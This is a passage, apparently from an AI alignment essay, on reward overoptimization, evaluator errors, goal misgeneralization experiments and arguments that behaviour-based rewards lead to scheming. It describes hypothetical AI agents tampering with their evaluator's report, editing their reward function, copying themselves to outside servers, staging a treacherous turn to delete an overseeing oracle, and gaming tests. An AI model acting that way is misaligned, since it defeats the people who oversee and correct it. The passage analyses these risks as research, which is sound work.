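| 0.1% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 1 | 99% |

If one plan in a hundred is good and the evaluator errs 10% of the time, only about eight in every hundred plans it passes are good, because it has many more bad plans to misjudge. A pass from an evaluator with error rate $\varepsilon$ multiplies the odds that a plan is good by $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. The odds start at 1 to 99, so an error rate of 1%, which multiplies them by 99, makes them even.

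Supporters of scalable oversight have a good reply to this, which is to add a second evaluator with a 1% error rate and require both to pass the plan. If their errors are independent, each pass multiplies the odds that a plan is good by 99, and 99% of the plans that pass both are good. But if the second evaluator makes the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at 50%.

The table assumes that the agent submits plans without regard to the evaluator's weaknesses, but training rewards plans that exploit them. Suppose each bad patch has a 1% chance of passing, independently of the others, and the agent tries 100 variants. The probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If one does, the reward function returns 1 for it, and the update makes the agent more likely to produce similar patches. A mistake that was rare among the patches the evaluator first saw then becomes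 common. A more inventive agent also submits stranger plans. Good plans may be even rarer among these, and the evaluator has had less practice judging them.

### Reward overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how real quality changes as a model is optimized against an imperfect score. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a large reward model provided the labels instead, and its score was treated as the true one. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized GPT-3-era language models to score well on the smaller reward models.

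They measured how far optimization had moved a model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the optimized model gives the same answers with the same probabilities as the original and grows as the two come apart. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the true score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

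The first formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The second is for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ sets how quickly optimization raises the true score at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the evaluator's faults reduce that gain later. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak in the true score at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Past the peak, the true score falls while the score used in training can keep rising. At twice the peak distance, the true score for best-of-$n$ is back where it started.

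Two mechanisms are at work here, and the first is selection for noise. If the evaluator's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is a fixed fraction of the gain in score, $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$, where $X$ is the quality and $Z$ the noise. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the quality, the fraction is 80%. Selection for noise therefore makes scores overstate the gain in quality, but it can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the second mechanism, the evaluator's failures out of distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after length has stopped helping.

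Some findings support the hopeful view. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline came later, and more training data also helped. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the evaluator noticeably more than one with 1.2 billion. However, Gao and colleagues cautioned that their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator on purpose and that the formulas might fail for models that could. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

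### Low error and high regret

Developers usually test an evaluator on a fixed collection of examples and report its average error. But they care about regret, the difference between the true value of the best available behaviour and the true value of the behaviour that training produces. Fluri and co-authors state that low error in a learned reward does not guarantee low regret.

For example, suppose one patch in 10,000 in the test data uses a trick that earns it a learned reward of 2, though its true value is 0. The learned reward is exactly right about every other patch, and the best of those is worth 1. The average error is $2/10{,}000 = 0.0002$, which looks excellent. But an agent that maximizes the learned reward uses the trick every time, so its regret is 1, the maximum possible. The average weights each mistake by how often it appears in the data, whereas the agent's losses depend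 on how often the agent exploits it.

A low enough average error would be sufficient if the data included every plan. If the rarest plan makes up a share $p$ of the data and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error on any single plan is at most $\varepsilon/p$, and the regret is at most $2\varepsilon/p$. In the example this bound is 4, which is no help when true values lie between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.02 would require an average error of one in a million. For a plan that never appears in the data, there is no bound.

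A common safeguard is to subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that whether this works depends on how rare the evaluator's largest errors are. If errors become rare quickly enough as they get larger (a "light tail"), loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value. If the errors have a heavy tail, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while doing no more good than the original model.

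For example, suppose that errors larger than $z$ occur with probability $1/z^2$. One answer in a trillion then gets at least a million points too many. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average reward by about 1,000 or more, yet its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.02, and the other 999 in every thousand answers are no better than before. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, which makes the penalty more likely to work, but they expect that future sources of reward might not have light tails.

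### Why a more accurate evaluator can teach more slowly

An evaluator that ranks every pair of answers correctly may still train an agent poorly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the differences between them. An evaluator could rank all patches correctly but give nearly equal scores to every patch the agent is currently likely to write, with large differences only for patches it almost never writes. The agent would then get very little indication of what to change.

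Reward variance, the variance of the scores across the answers that the current model tends to give, limits how quickly training can raise the expected reward. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a fixed increase grows at least in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer.

They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the source of true scores. One evaluator ranked answers in the same order as the true scores but with smaller gaps between them, so it had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.11. Others ranked only 59% to 66% of the model's own answers correctly but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. Training with the perfectly accurate evaluator raised the true score more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of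 passes through the data, training with an imperfect evaluator also worked better than training on the true scores.

That finding is about speed; with longer training, the imperfect evaluators stopped helping sooner, and the true score could start to fall. For best-of-$n$ sampling, Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate evaluator is always the best choice. So accuracy still protects against reward hacking, but the evaluator must also distinguish between the things the agent being trained is likely to do. An evaluator that works well for training one agent can work poorly for another, so developers can't certify it once for every later agent.

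### Choosing between plans for the same task

An evaluator can also look reliable across many tasks but help little in choosing among plans for one task. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 user requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many teams would consider acceptable. But picking the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

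Much of the agreement was about which requests had good answers in general. Once Landesberg compared only answers to the same request, the correlation fell to 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs. When it compared two answers directly, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when it used scores on the same pairs. That set included some easy pairs, and the advantage was less consistent in stricter tests with four answers.

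The maintenance agent's planner makes this kind of choice, since all the plans it compares are for the same job. Group relative policy optimization also needs an evaluator that can rank answers to the same problem, because subtracting the group's mean removes the part of the score that reflects how hard the problem is. Landesberg did not measure training, but an evaluator whose scores mostly reflect which jobs are hard would probably guide training poorly too.

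### Panels of evaluators

Using several evaluators is the obvious way to get the independent second opinion that the base-rate example called for. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much a panel can help. If each of $J$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between the errors of two judges is $\rho$, the error of their mean score has variance

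$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

The panel is therefore equivalent to $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent judges. In their tests with language-model evaluators, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Assuming equal variances, this implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

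All the judges make the dangerous errors together, so disagreement within the panel doesn't reveal them. If every judge adds two points to an answer that deserves a 5, it gets the same scores as an answer that deserves a 7. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can separate these cases, so developers need outside evidence, such as the result of running the program. In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, weighted voting helped human judges, but none of the panel methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges. Shared errors might also explain that result.

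One of Afrin and Shihab's experiments resembles the base-rate example. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of several hundred school mathematics problems, and about 3% of its answers were right. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the 120 test problems, and choosing by the average score of five judges found a correct answer for 10% of the test problems. Across all possible panels, five judges did better than one by about three percentage points and overstated the quality of their choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average.

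More search makes a panel's mistakes matter more, but the effect grows slowly if large errors are rare enough. Afrin and Shihab prove a bound on regret that grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$, where $K$ is the number of candidates, so going from 32 candidates to a million only doubles it. The bound requires the judges' errors to stay equally well behaved as the search adapts to their scores. Afrin and Shihab say this condition may fail when an agent trains against the panel.

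### Retraining the evaluator and limiting the search

The most direct reply to overoptimization is to keep correcting the evaluator. Once the maintenance agent starts renaming unsafe functions, the engineer labels those patches as insecure, the developers retrain the evaluator, and the trick stops paying. Gao and colleagues estimated how much this could help. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, adding up the stages gives

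$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d + \beta_{\text{RL}}\log k\right).$$

The peak moves $k$ times further out and becomes $k$ times higher. Ten rounds of retraining would let the agent gain ten times as much before its true performance declined. This is the best quantitative support for the claim that continued training catches errors, but it assumes that the two coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to break down when the stages become very short.

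The formula also depends on the new labels being right. In the experiment they always were, because the large reward model defined the true score. An engineer who can't see what is wrong with a patch will approve it in every round, and retraining will make the evaluator more confident in the mistake. Retraining therefore fixes an evaluator that has failed to learn what its labelers know. When the labelers themselves can't see the mistake, the improvement has to come from debate, critics or outside tests.

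Developers can also optimize less by stopping training early, choosing among fewer plans or penalizing distance from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early, though they suspected that other settings might give a different result. To know when to stop, developers need a measure of true quality that the agent isn't trained on, and they have to use it sparingly or it becomes another optimization target.

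Restricting the search also has a drawback when good plans are rare. If 1% of candidate plans are good and the planner considers only eight, there is about an 8% chance that at least one is good. A set of 8,000 plans will almost certainly include dozens of good ones, but also thousands of bad ones that the evaluator could mistake for good. Restricting the search works well if the original model already proposes mostly decent plans, as it may for routine patches. It is much less useful for the unusual plans that people can't judge, which were the reason for wanting a better evaluator.

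## The view that two problems remain even with a perfect evaluator

Suppose the developers overcome all these difficulties and the maintenance agent's evaluator never makes a mistake. It gives every secure patch a reward of 1 and every insecure patch a reward of 0. Byrnes thinks the agent could still learn the wrong goal, so a perfect evaluator would solve outer alignment but not inner alignment.

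His reason is that the planner uses the value function, not the reward function. In the 2025 exchange, Byrnes imagined a programmer who somehow wrote a reward function that perfectly measured how far the agent's behaviour advanced humanity's extrapolated preferences. The agent would still pursue whatever its value function rated highly, which need not match the reward.

### Mistakes that later rewards cannot correct

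People sometimes act against their own reward function. An addictive drug would strongly trigger a person's innate reward, but many people refuse to try one because they don't want to become addicted. Some people who drink too much take disulfiram, which makes alcohol unpleasant. Byrnes describes this as, in effect, editing their reward function to agree with their value function. We usually approve, because we side with the person. Programmers would be less happy if their agent rewrote its reward function to suit its current goals.

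Byrnes doesn't think every mismatch is dangerous, because later rewards usually correct a mistaken value. Suppose the value function rates the renaming trick at 0.9 when it is worth 0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 0 each time, the estimate after $n$ attempts is $0.9 \times 0.9^n$, which drops below 0.5 after the sixth attempt. Six bad patches may be tolerable if engineers can reverse them.

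Some plans only need to succeed once. If the agent edits the reward function so that it always returns 1, every later update will reinforce the mistake. If it copies itself to an outside server, a low reward afterwards won't bring the copy back. Byrnes also worries about actions that the agent avoids. If its value function rates "ask the engineer" too low, the agent never asks, so even a perfect evaluator never gets to give the reward that would raise the estimate.

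Towards_Keeperhood thought that Byrnes still relied too much on self-correction, because a sufficiently coherent agent would protect its goals from further change. Byrnes agreed that self-modification was an important example of an irreversible action. Towards_Keeperhood also pointed to conclusions that no reward would correct. A person might decide that all sentient minds matter, or that only minds of flesh and blood do, and Towards_Keeperhood thought the brain's innate reward would not respond to either. Byrnes disagreed about the human case, since he thinks that merely believing a program is suffering can trigger an innate reward. But an evaluator that scores only behaviour can't correct an agent's conclusion about which minds matter until the agent acts on it.

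### An oracle that judges every action

Towards_Keeperhood initially suggested that good enough scoring would make inner alignment unnecessary. If an all-knowing oracle told the agent how good each action is according to people's extrapolated preferences, the agent could explore a little and always take the highest-rated action. Towards_Keeperhood soon dropped the argument, but Byrnes's answer helps show where the inner problem comes from.

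Byrnes objected that nobody can rate an action without some expectation of what the agent will do next. For example, whether "The" is a good first word depends on the rest of the agent's sentence. He therefore filled in the thought experiment in two ways.

In one version, the agent acts without planning, takes only reversible steps and undoes any that the oracle rejects. Byrnes accepts that this would work and that inner alignment would be unnecessary. The agent has no plans for a value function to score wrongly, but the oracle supplies nearly all of the intelligence. Suppose a repair takes ten edits, and at each point one possible edit in a hundred is right. If the oracle rejects every wrong edit, random guessing takes about 1,000 attempts. If the agent only finds out at the end whether all ten were right, guessing takes about $100^{10}$ attempts, or a hundred billion billion.

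In the other version, the agent is intelligent and plans ahead, and the oracle predicts its behaviour as well as possible without reading its mind. The agent's motives now matter, because an agent that wants to be rid of the oracle can behave innocuously until it can delete the oracle's code. Researchers call this a treacherous turn. Developers might prevent it by ensuring the agent never gets the opportunity, but then they are relying on containment instead of on the agent's goal.

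An oracle that knew everything, including the agent's plans, would reject the first step towards the deletion. But it would then be judging the agent's thoughts as well as its behaviour, so it would no longer be the behaviorist evaluator that Byrnes's split assumes. Real agents fall between his two versions. The maintenance agent's edits to a test copy are reversible, but sending customer records to another company is not. Developers can make the agent's goal matter less by restricting it to reversible steps that they check one at a time, but they then lose much of the benefit of its planning.

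### Two value functions that fit the same rewards

Even without a treacherous turn, the agent could learn to value the wrong thing. Its value function might favor plans that leave the service secure, or plans that lead the evaluator to report that it is secure. These differ if the agent finds a way to alter the report. Altering it would be reward tampering, which means raising the reward by changing the evaluator, its inputs or its output.

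Let $\phi_S$ be 1 if the service is secure and 0 otherwise, and let $\phi_E$ be 1 if the evaluator reports that it is secure and 0 otherwise. The value function is

$$V = w_S\,\phi_S + w_E\,\phi_E ,$$

and the reward equals $\phi_E$, because the reward function has only the report to go on. Treat each patch as a separate task, so that no later rewards count.

An agent submits 1,000 patches, half of them secure, to an imperfect evaluator that misjudges 2% of each kind. A value function based only on whether the patches are secure predicts the wrong reward 20 times, while one based only on the evaluator's report always predicts the reward correctly.

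Because of this difference, each mistake by the evaluator shifts credit from security to the report. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. When the evaluator is right, the value function predicts the reward correctly and the weights stay the same. When the evaluator passes an insecure patch, only $\phi_E$ is 1. The value function predicts 0.5, the reward is 1, and $w_E$ rises by 0.05. When the evaluator rejects a secure patch, only $\phi_S$ is 1. The prediction is again 0.5, but the reward is 0, so $w_S$ falls by 0.05. The weights settle only at $w_S = 0$ and $w_E = 1$.

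With a perfect evaluator, the two features match for every patch in training, so their weights change by equal amounts until they add up to 1. An agent that starts with equal weights on security and the report ends with both at 0.5, while one that starts with more weight on the report ends with the same difference between the two.

Suppose the agent finds a hole that is hard to repair. An honest attempt works with probability $p$, while altering the report is certain to work. If the weights sum to 1 and the evaluator is perfect, the honest attempt has value $p$ and tampering has value $w_E$, so the agent tampers whenever $p < w_E$. With equal weights, it tampers if the honest attempt has less than an even chance of working. After long training with the imperfect evaluator, it always prefers to tamper, since even a sound repair passes only 98% of the time.

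So a perfect evaluator avoids teaching the agent to prefer the report, but it provides no evidence against that preference. An evaluator that is better but still imperfect helps less. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.02% makes the harmful updates a hundred times rarer, but over a long enough run the weights still end up in the same place. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* also raises a practical problem. A perfect reward signal may take too many resources to use throughout training, so developers would train a less demanding reward model to stand in for it. The agent could then exploit that model's mistakes.

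*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar case. An agent learns to predict whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. It may learn to predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on adversarial code. The paper uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not outside it.

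A perfect evaluator makes some ties easier to break. If developers suspect that the agent values "the scanner will find nothing", they can set up cases in which the scanner finds nothing but a hole remains, and the evaluator will correctly give those patches 0. They can't separate the evaluator's report from the reward this way, because the reward follows that report in every case they add. Letting the agent tamper with a decoy report and then giving it 0 would teach it not to value the decoy, but the real report would still match the reward.

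Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe how such a goal could become dangerous. In their hypothetical example, programmers train an AI to write code that people will merge into a project, and it learns the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button. At first the best way to do this is to write useful code. Later, the AI secretly copies itself to other computers, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues call the details quite implausible but say they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. A value function that assigns value only to the report also predicts the reward correctly when the agent tampers, which is one reason Byrnes himself has doubts about the split.

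### Experiments with a correct reward

Experiments have confirmed that an agent can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

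The fix required little change to the training levels in this case. Goal generalization improved greatly when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In Shah and colleagues' replication, which averaged results over 10 training runs, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to learn to reach coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value function. Over 950 images, it gave much higher values near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the value function and the part of the agent that chose actions had learned different wrong goals.

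That mismatch may be less of a problem for Byrnes's agent. The CoinRun agent chose actions with a separate network that had learned from the value function's estimates, and it did not plan with a world model. A planner that uses the value function directly would follow it more closely, including its mistakes.

In another test, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It's hard to call this a mistake, since the rewards had never distinguished color from shape. But agents can also stick with a wrong goal after the rewards provide some evidence against it. When the cheese's position in a maze varied within a small region near the top right corner, the agent still used the location as a proxy for the cheese, and kept doing so until the region was quite large.

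One of Shah and colleagues' agents could even observe its rewards while it acted. It learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a bot that visited them in that order. When the researchers replaced the bot with one that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent acting at random. The penalties gave it the information it needed to stop following and explore, but it had not learned to use them that way during training.

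The closest match to Byrnes's worry about late correction is an agent that was rewarded for chopping down trees and never stopped learning. Trees grew back faster when more of them were left. As the agent got better at chopping, it usually cut down all the trees, then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. In a version where trees couldn't regrow once they were all gone, the agent still cut them all down, and no later reward could undo the damage.

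These experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but they provide little evidence about how often it does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. The agents also did simple tasks, so a person could see what had gone wrong and add the missing situations to the training. That would be harder to do with an agent that comes up with plans nobody anticipated.

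### Later tests and possible remedies

Researchers have since looked for remedies that don't require developers to guess the right situations. *CoinRun* (2023) reported that an agent could generalize correctly after first training only on levels with the coin at the right. The agent used a method called concept extrapolation and kept learning on levels with coins elsewhere, without reward information from them.

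*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimize its largest expected regret on any level instead of maximizing its average reward. Suppose running to the right works on 999 levels out of 1,000 and falls one point short of the best possible reward on the other. The average loss is only 0.001, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average can leave the wrong goal in place. Training that minimizes the largest expected regret can't leave it in place, because the regret on the remaining level is 1.

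The paper proves a version of this claim. Goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes expected reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In tests on simple grid worlds, a standard method that samples random levels led to goal misgeneralization. Methods that favor high-regret levels were more robust, although they did not always find the policy the theory calls for. The approach works only if some of the possible training levels distinguish the goals and the reward is correct on those levels, so a better evaluator makes this kind of training more useful.

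Predicting which goal an agent will learn would also help. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict how an agent will behave in unfamiliar environments from how developers trained it. The study covers more than 100 training pipelines and tests each on more than 250 such environments. It pays particular attention to the order of training stages, since developers often train an agent on several goals in sequence.

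More varied training may favor a different wrong goal. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to examine when training selects for reasoning about how to get reward. It suggests that such reasoning is more likely to emerge as training becomes more diverse, and that enough diversity can outweigh a low initial probability. This is plausible because "get reward" helps with every task, while "reach the end of the level" helps with only one game. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. If so, varied training could remove narrow mistakes, such as running past the coin, but make an agent more likely to value the evaluator's report. A toy model is weak evidence for this, but it is a reason not to assume that success on CoinRun will carry over.

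### Cases in language models

Language models can also learn the wrong goal from correct examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of arithmetic with two unknowns. Each example included a question to the user about each unknown before the answer. When they then gave Gopher 6 + 2 to evaluate, it output "What's 6?" The examples were consistent with always asking a question first, so Gopher produced one even when the prompt contained all the information.

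It is less clear whether goal misgeneralization explains why InstructGPT, an early chatbot trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training included few harmful questions, it may have learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they may have rewarded such answers. One of the system's developers guessed that the labelers had disagreed.

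In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Ariana Azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout found that training on perfectly labelled outcomes can still make a model more likely to game tests, even when the training and test tasks come from the same distribution. They used a form of context distillation, in which a model writes answers under one prompt and then learns to produce them under another. The 146 training answers were honest solutions to programming problems. Azarbal checked many by hand and removed two or three that an AI judge had wrongly accepted.

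However, according to the analysis added to the post, half of the reasoning traces behind those answers mentioned a test case, 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified one of the tests as incorrect. This is probably because training reinforced the reasoning along with the answers. The experiment is small and deliberately constructed, but it fits Byrnes's description of inner misalignment as doing the right thing for the wrong reasons.

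### The argument that behaviorist rewards lead to scheming

Byrnes goes further in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), arguing that any reward based only on outward behaviour will eventually produce an agent that schemes. Such an agent pretends to be cooperative while looking for opportunities to do something terrible, even if it never finds one. He is mainly concerned with brain-like agents that plan, but thinks the argument would also apply to language models if most of their abilities came from reinforcement learning.

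Byrnes observes that reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that get high rewards. A copy of the agent loose on the internet would help with almost any task, because it could earn or steal money, buy computing power and blackmail the people who set the reward. Byrnes admits that this argument is not conclusive, since training doesn't always find the most effective strategy. His main argument is that developers can punish lying and stealing only when they notice them, so the agent receives the same rewards as if they were punishing it for getting caught. Because some violations will always go unnoticed, "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" fits the rewards better than "follow the rules".

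This works like the two value functions and depends just as much on the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator caught every violation, training would favor neither rule. Byrnes thinks perfect detection is impossible, which is reasonable for an evaluator that can't see what the agent is thinking. But then his argument shows that a very good evaluator is dangerous, not that a perfect one would produce a schemer.

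The same condition affects his answer to an objection about simplicity. The objection is that an agent might learn "follow the rules" by default because it is the simpler rule. Byrnes replies that value functions can easily learn exceptions, just as an agent playing Pac-Man can learn that ghosts are bad to touch except when they turn blue. He thinks simplicity could decide what the agent learns only if it had no evidence either way, and a real agent will have seen sneaky rule-breaking pay off. With a perfect evaluator, though, the agent would have no such evidence, so simplicity could matter.

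Developers might try to catch more violations with honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. Byrnes thinks they are a useful check but won't change what the agent wants. A prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes will still leave if a riot kills the guards and the front door is open. The punishments taught him which escapes fail but didn't make him want to get out any less. The analogy is persuasive for an agent that already wants to escape, but weaker for one whose wants are still forming, because the prisoner valued freedom before anyone punished him.

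Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about another proposal, a reward function that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". Byrnes first replied that AI assistants would not be perfect judges. In the discussion under the post, Rohin Shah, the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, answered that they only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. He also accused Byrnes of assuming that hostile AI would have perfect abilities while helpful AI would be flawed.

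Byrnes revised that part of the post and conceded that capable assistants might keep an agent from drifting too far towards scheming. But he distinguished what an agent can do from what it would like to do. A child who enjoys climbing trees may also want to go to outer space. Adults can easily stop him from taking a rocket, but it is much harder to stop him from wanting to go.

Both have a point. As long as the evaluator's mistakes are rare and random, even an agent that values only the report does best by writing secure patches, so Shah's condition is enough for good behaviour. That condition doesn't give the agent a better goal, so the agent will behave differently once it finds a mistake it can predict.

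Shah also argued that rewards cover only a limited period, so an agent should want power only if power increases its reward within that period. Byrnes replied that an agent can plan further ahead than that, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. Another commenter expected the reward period to grow to a year or even ten years, since many of the most valuable tasks take that long. Shah's argument seems stronger for systems trained on short tasks than for the agents Byrnes has in mind.

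One commenter asked whether an evaluator that reads the agent's thoughts would do any better, since an agent could also learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes thinks some rewards based on an agent's thoughts do fail for this reason, but he had not yet worked out exactly how others avoid it.

A different remedy is to make the agent cautious when it is unsure what is good. Byrnes had objected that penalizing unfamiliar plans would also stop the agent from having new ideas. A commenter suggested subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty, such as five standard deviations, from a plan's estimated value. A plan with an estimate of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would then score −0.5. If a safe experiment reduced the standard deviation to 0.05 and left the estimate unchanged, the score would rise to 0.75, so the agent could still pursue new ideas after investigating them.

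Shah and colleagues' 2022 paper discusses a related approach, in which the agent keeps every goal that fits its training and defers to people when those goals conflict. This addresses the tie. A value function based on the report assigns 1 to tampering with it, while one based on security assigns 0, so an agent that keeps both would notice the conflict and ask. But many other goals also fit the rewards, and an agent that acts only when none of them conflict may do very little. The agent also needs "the service is secure" among its candidate goals, which a perfect evaluator can't guarantee.

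## The view that the outer and inner split should be given up

Even flawless scores from the evaluator don't determine which goal an agent learns, so "make the learned goal match the reward" may be a poor description of the remaining work. Some researchers want to drop the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" altogether, though their reasons differ.

### Agreement with rewards that nobody gave

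Towards_Keeperhood argued that "internalizing the reward" has no definite meaning out of distribution. Any agent whose goal fits the training rewards has internalized the reward as far as anyone can tell from training, and these goals differ only on plans that nobody has scored.

Suppose a perfect evaluator has scored the maintenance agent only on patches. Both "attackers cannot read or change the records" and "customers can rely on their records" are goals that fit the scores, because every patch in training that served one also served the other. Then the planner proposes deleting all the records. This meets the first goal, since attackers have nothing left to read, but it fails the second, and nothing in the training rewards distinguished the two.

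The number of such goals doubles with each kind of plan that training never covered. If the planner can generate ten such kinds, and each can be good or bad under a given goal, then $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of ratings fit the rewards equally well. A more accurate evaluator corrects mistakes about the kinds of plan that training did cover, but it doesn't narrow down the 1,024. To do that, developers must either score new kinds of plan or know how the agent tends to generalize.

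Towards_Keeperhood therefore wanted to ask how to make the value function generalize from the reward as designers want. Human minds seem to contain machinery, difficult to describe precisely, that leads people to a narrow cluster of the goals their rewards allow. Towards_Keeperhood thought a mind with a different design would probably end up with goals outside that cluster. Designers could instead try to give the agent the goal of fulfilling humanity's extrapolated preferences. That goal might be simpler to learn, because the agent could infer those preferences by observing people.

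Towards_Keeperhood separately listed the question of whether the agent values the security of the service, the evaluator's report, or some other cause of the reward. Byrnes puts both problems under one heading, "ambiguity in the reward signal".

Byrnes agreed with all this in spirit but not in terminology. He thought Towards_Keeperhood was listing reasons why inner alignment might fail, and he still found the split useful for cataloguing failures. Suppose one reward function gives reward exactly when the agent behaves as the designers want, and another sometimes rewards unwanted behaviour. As long as rewards depend only on behaviour, Byrnes expects that replacing the accurate function with the inaccurate one would only make things worse. It is therefore useful to have a name for scoring errors, even if removing them doesn't settle the agent's goal.

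This defends the outer half better than the inner half. Byrnes defines inner alignment as agreement with the reward that a plan would eventually bring. If the reward function is a program that will still be running, there is a fact about what it would return after the agent deletes the records, but there may be no such fact if the evaluator is a person who would answer "I don't know yet". In either case, a reward that the agent never received played no part in its updates, so it can't explain what the agent learned.

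### The pull-request quiz

Hypothetical rewards also make it hard to sort failures into the two classes. An alignment researcher described two scenarios to more than ten people who worked on alignment full time. In the first, an AI writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, and earns a reward each time programmers merge one. The programmers merge the useful ones and never misjudge a pull request during training. Once deployed, the AI builds farms where people must spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. In the second, the AI also noticed it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers while already planning to take over.

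Most of the group called the scenario that didn't mention the hidden plan an outer failure, and almost everyone called the scenario that did mention it an inner failure. These answers are inconsistent, because the hidden plan only adds detail to the same story. If the story is clearly an inner failure with that detail, then without it the story is either an inner failure or ambiguous.

The answer depends on the rule used to sort the failures:

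| Rule | Without the hidden plan | With the hidden plan |
|---|---|---|
| The intended score is how well the change works, as a programmer judges it | Inner | Inner |
| The intended score is the chance that a programmer merges the change | Outer | Outer |
| Feedback is good if it rewards good behaviour and nothing else | Inner | Inner |
| Feedback is good if it also requires good reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |

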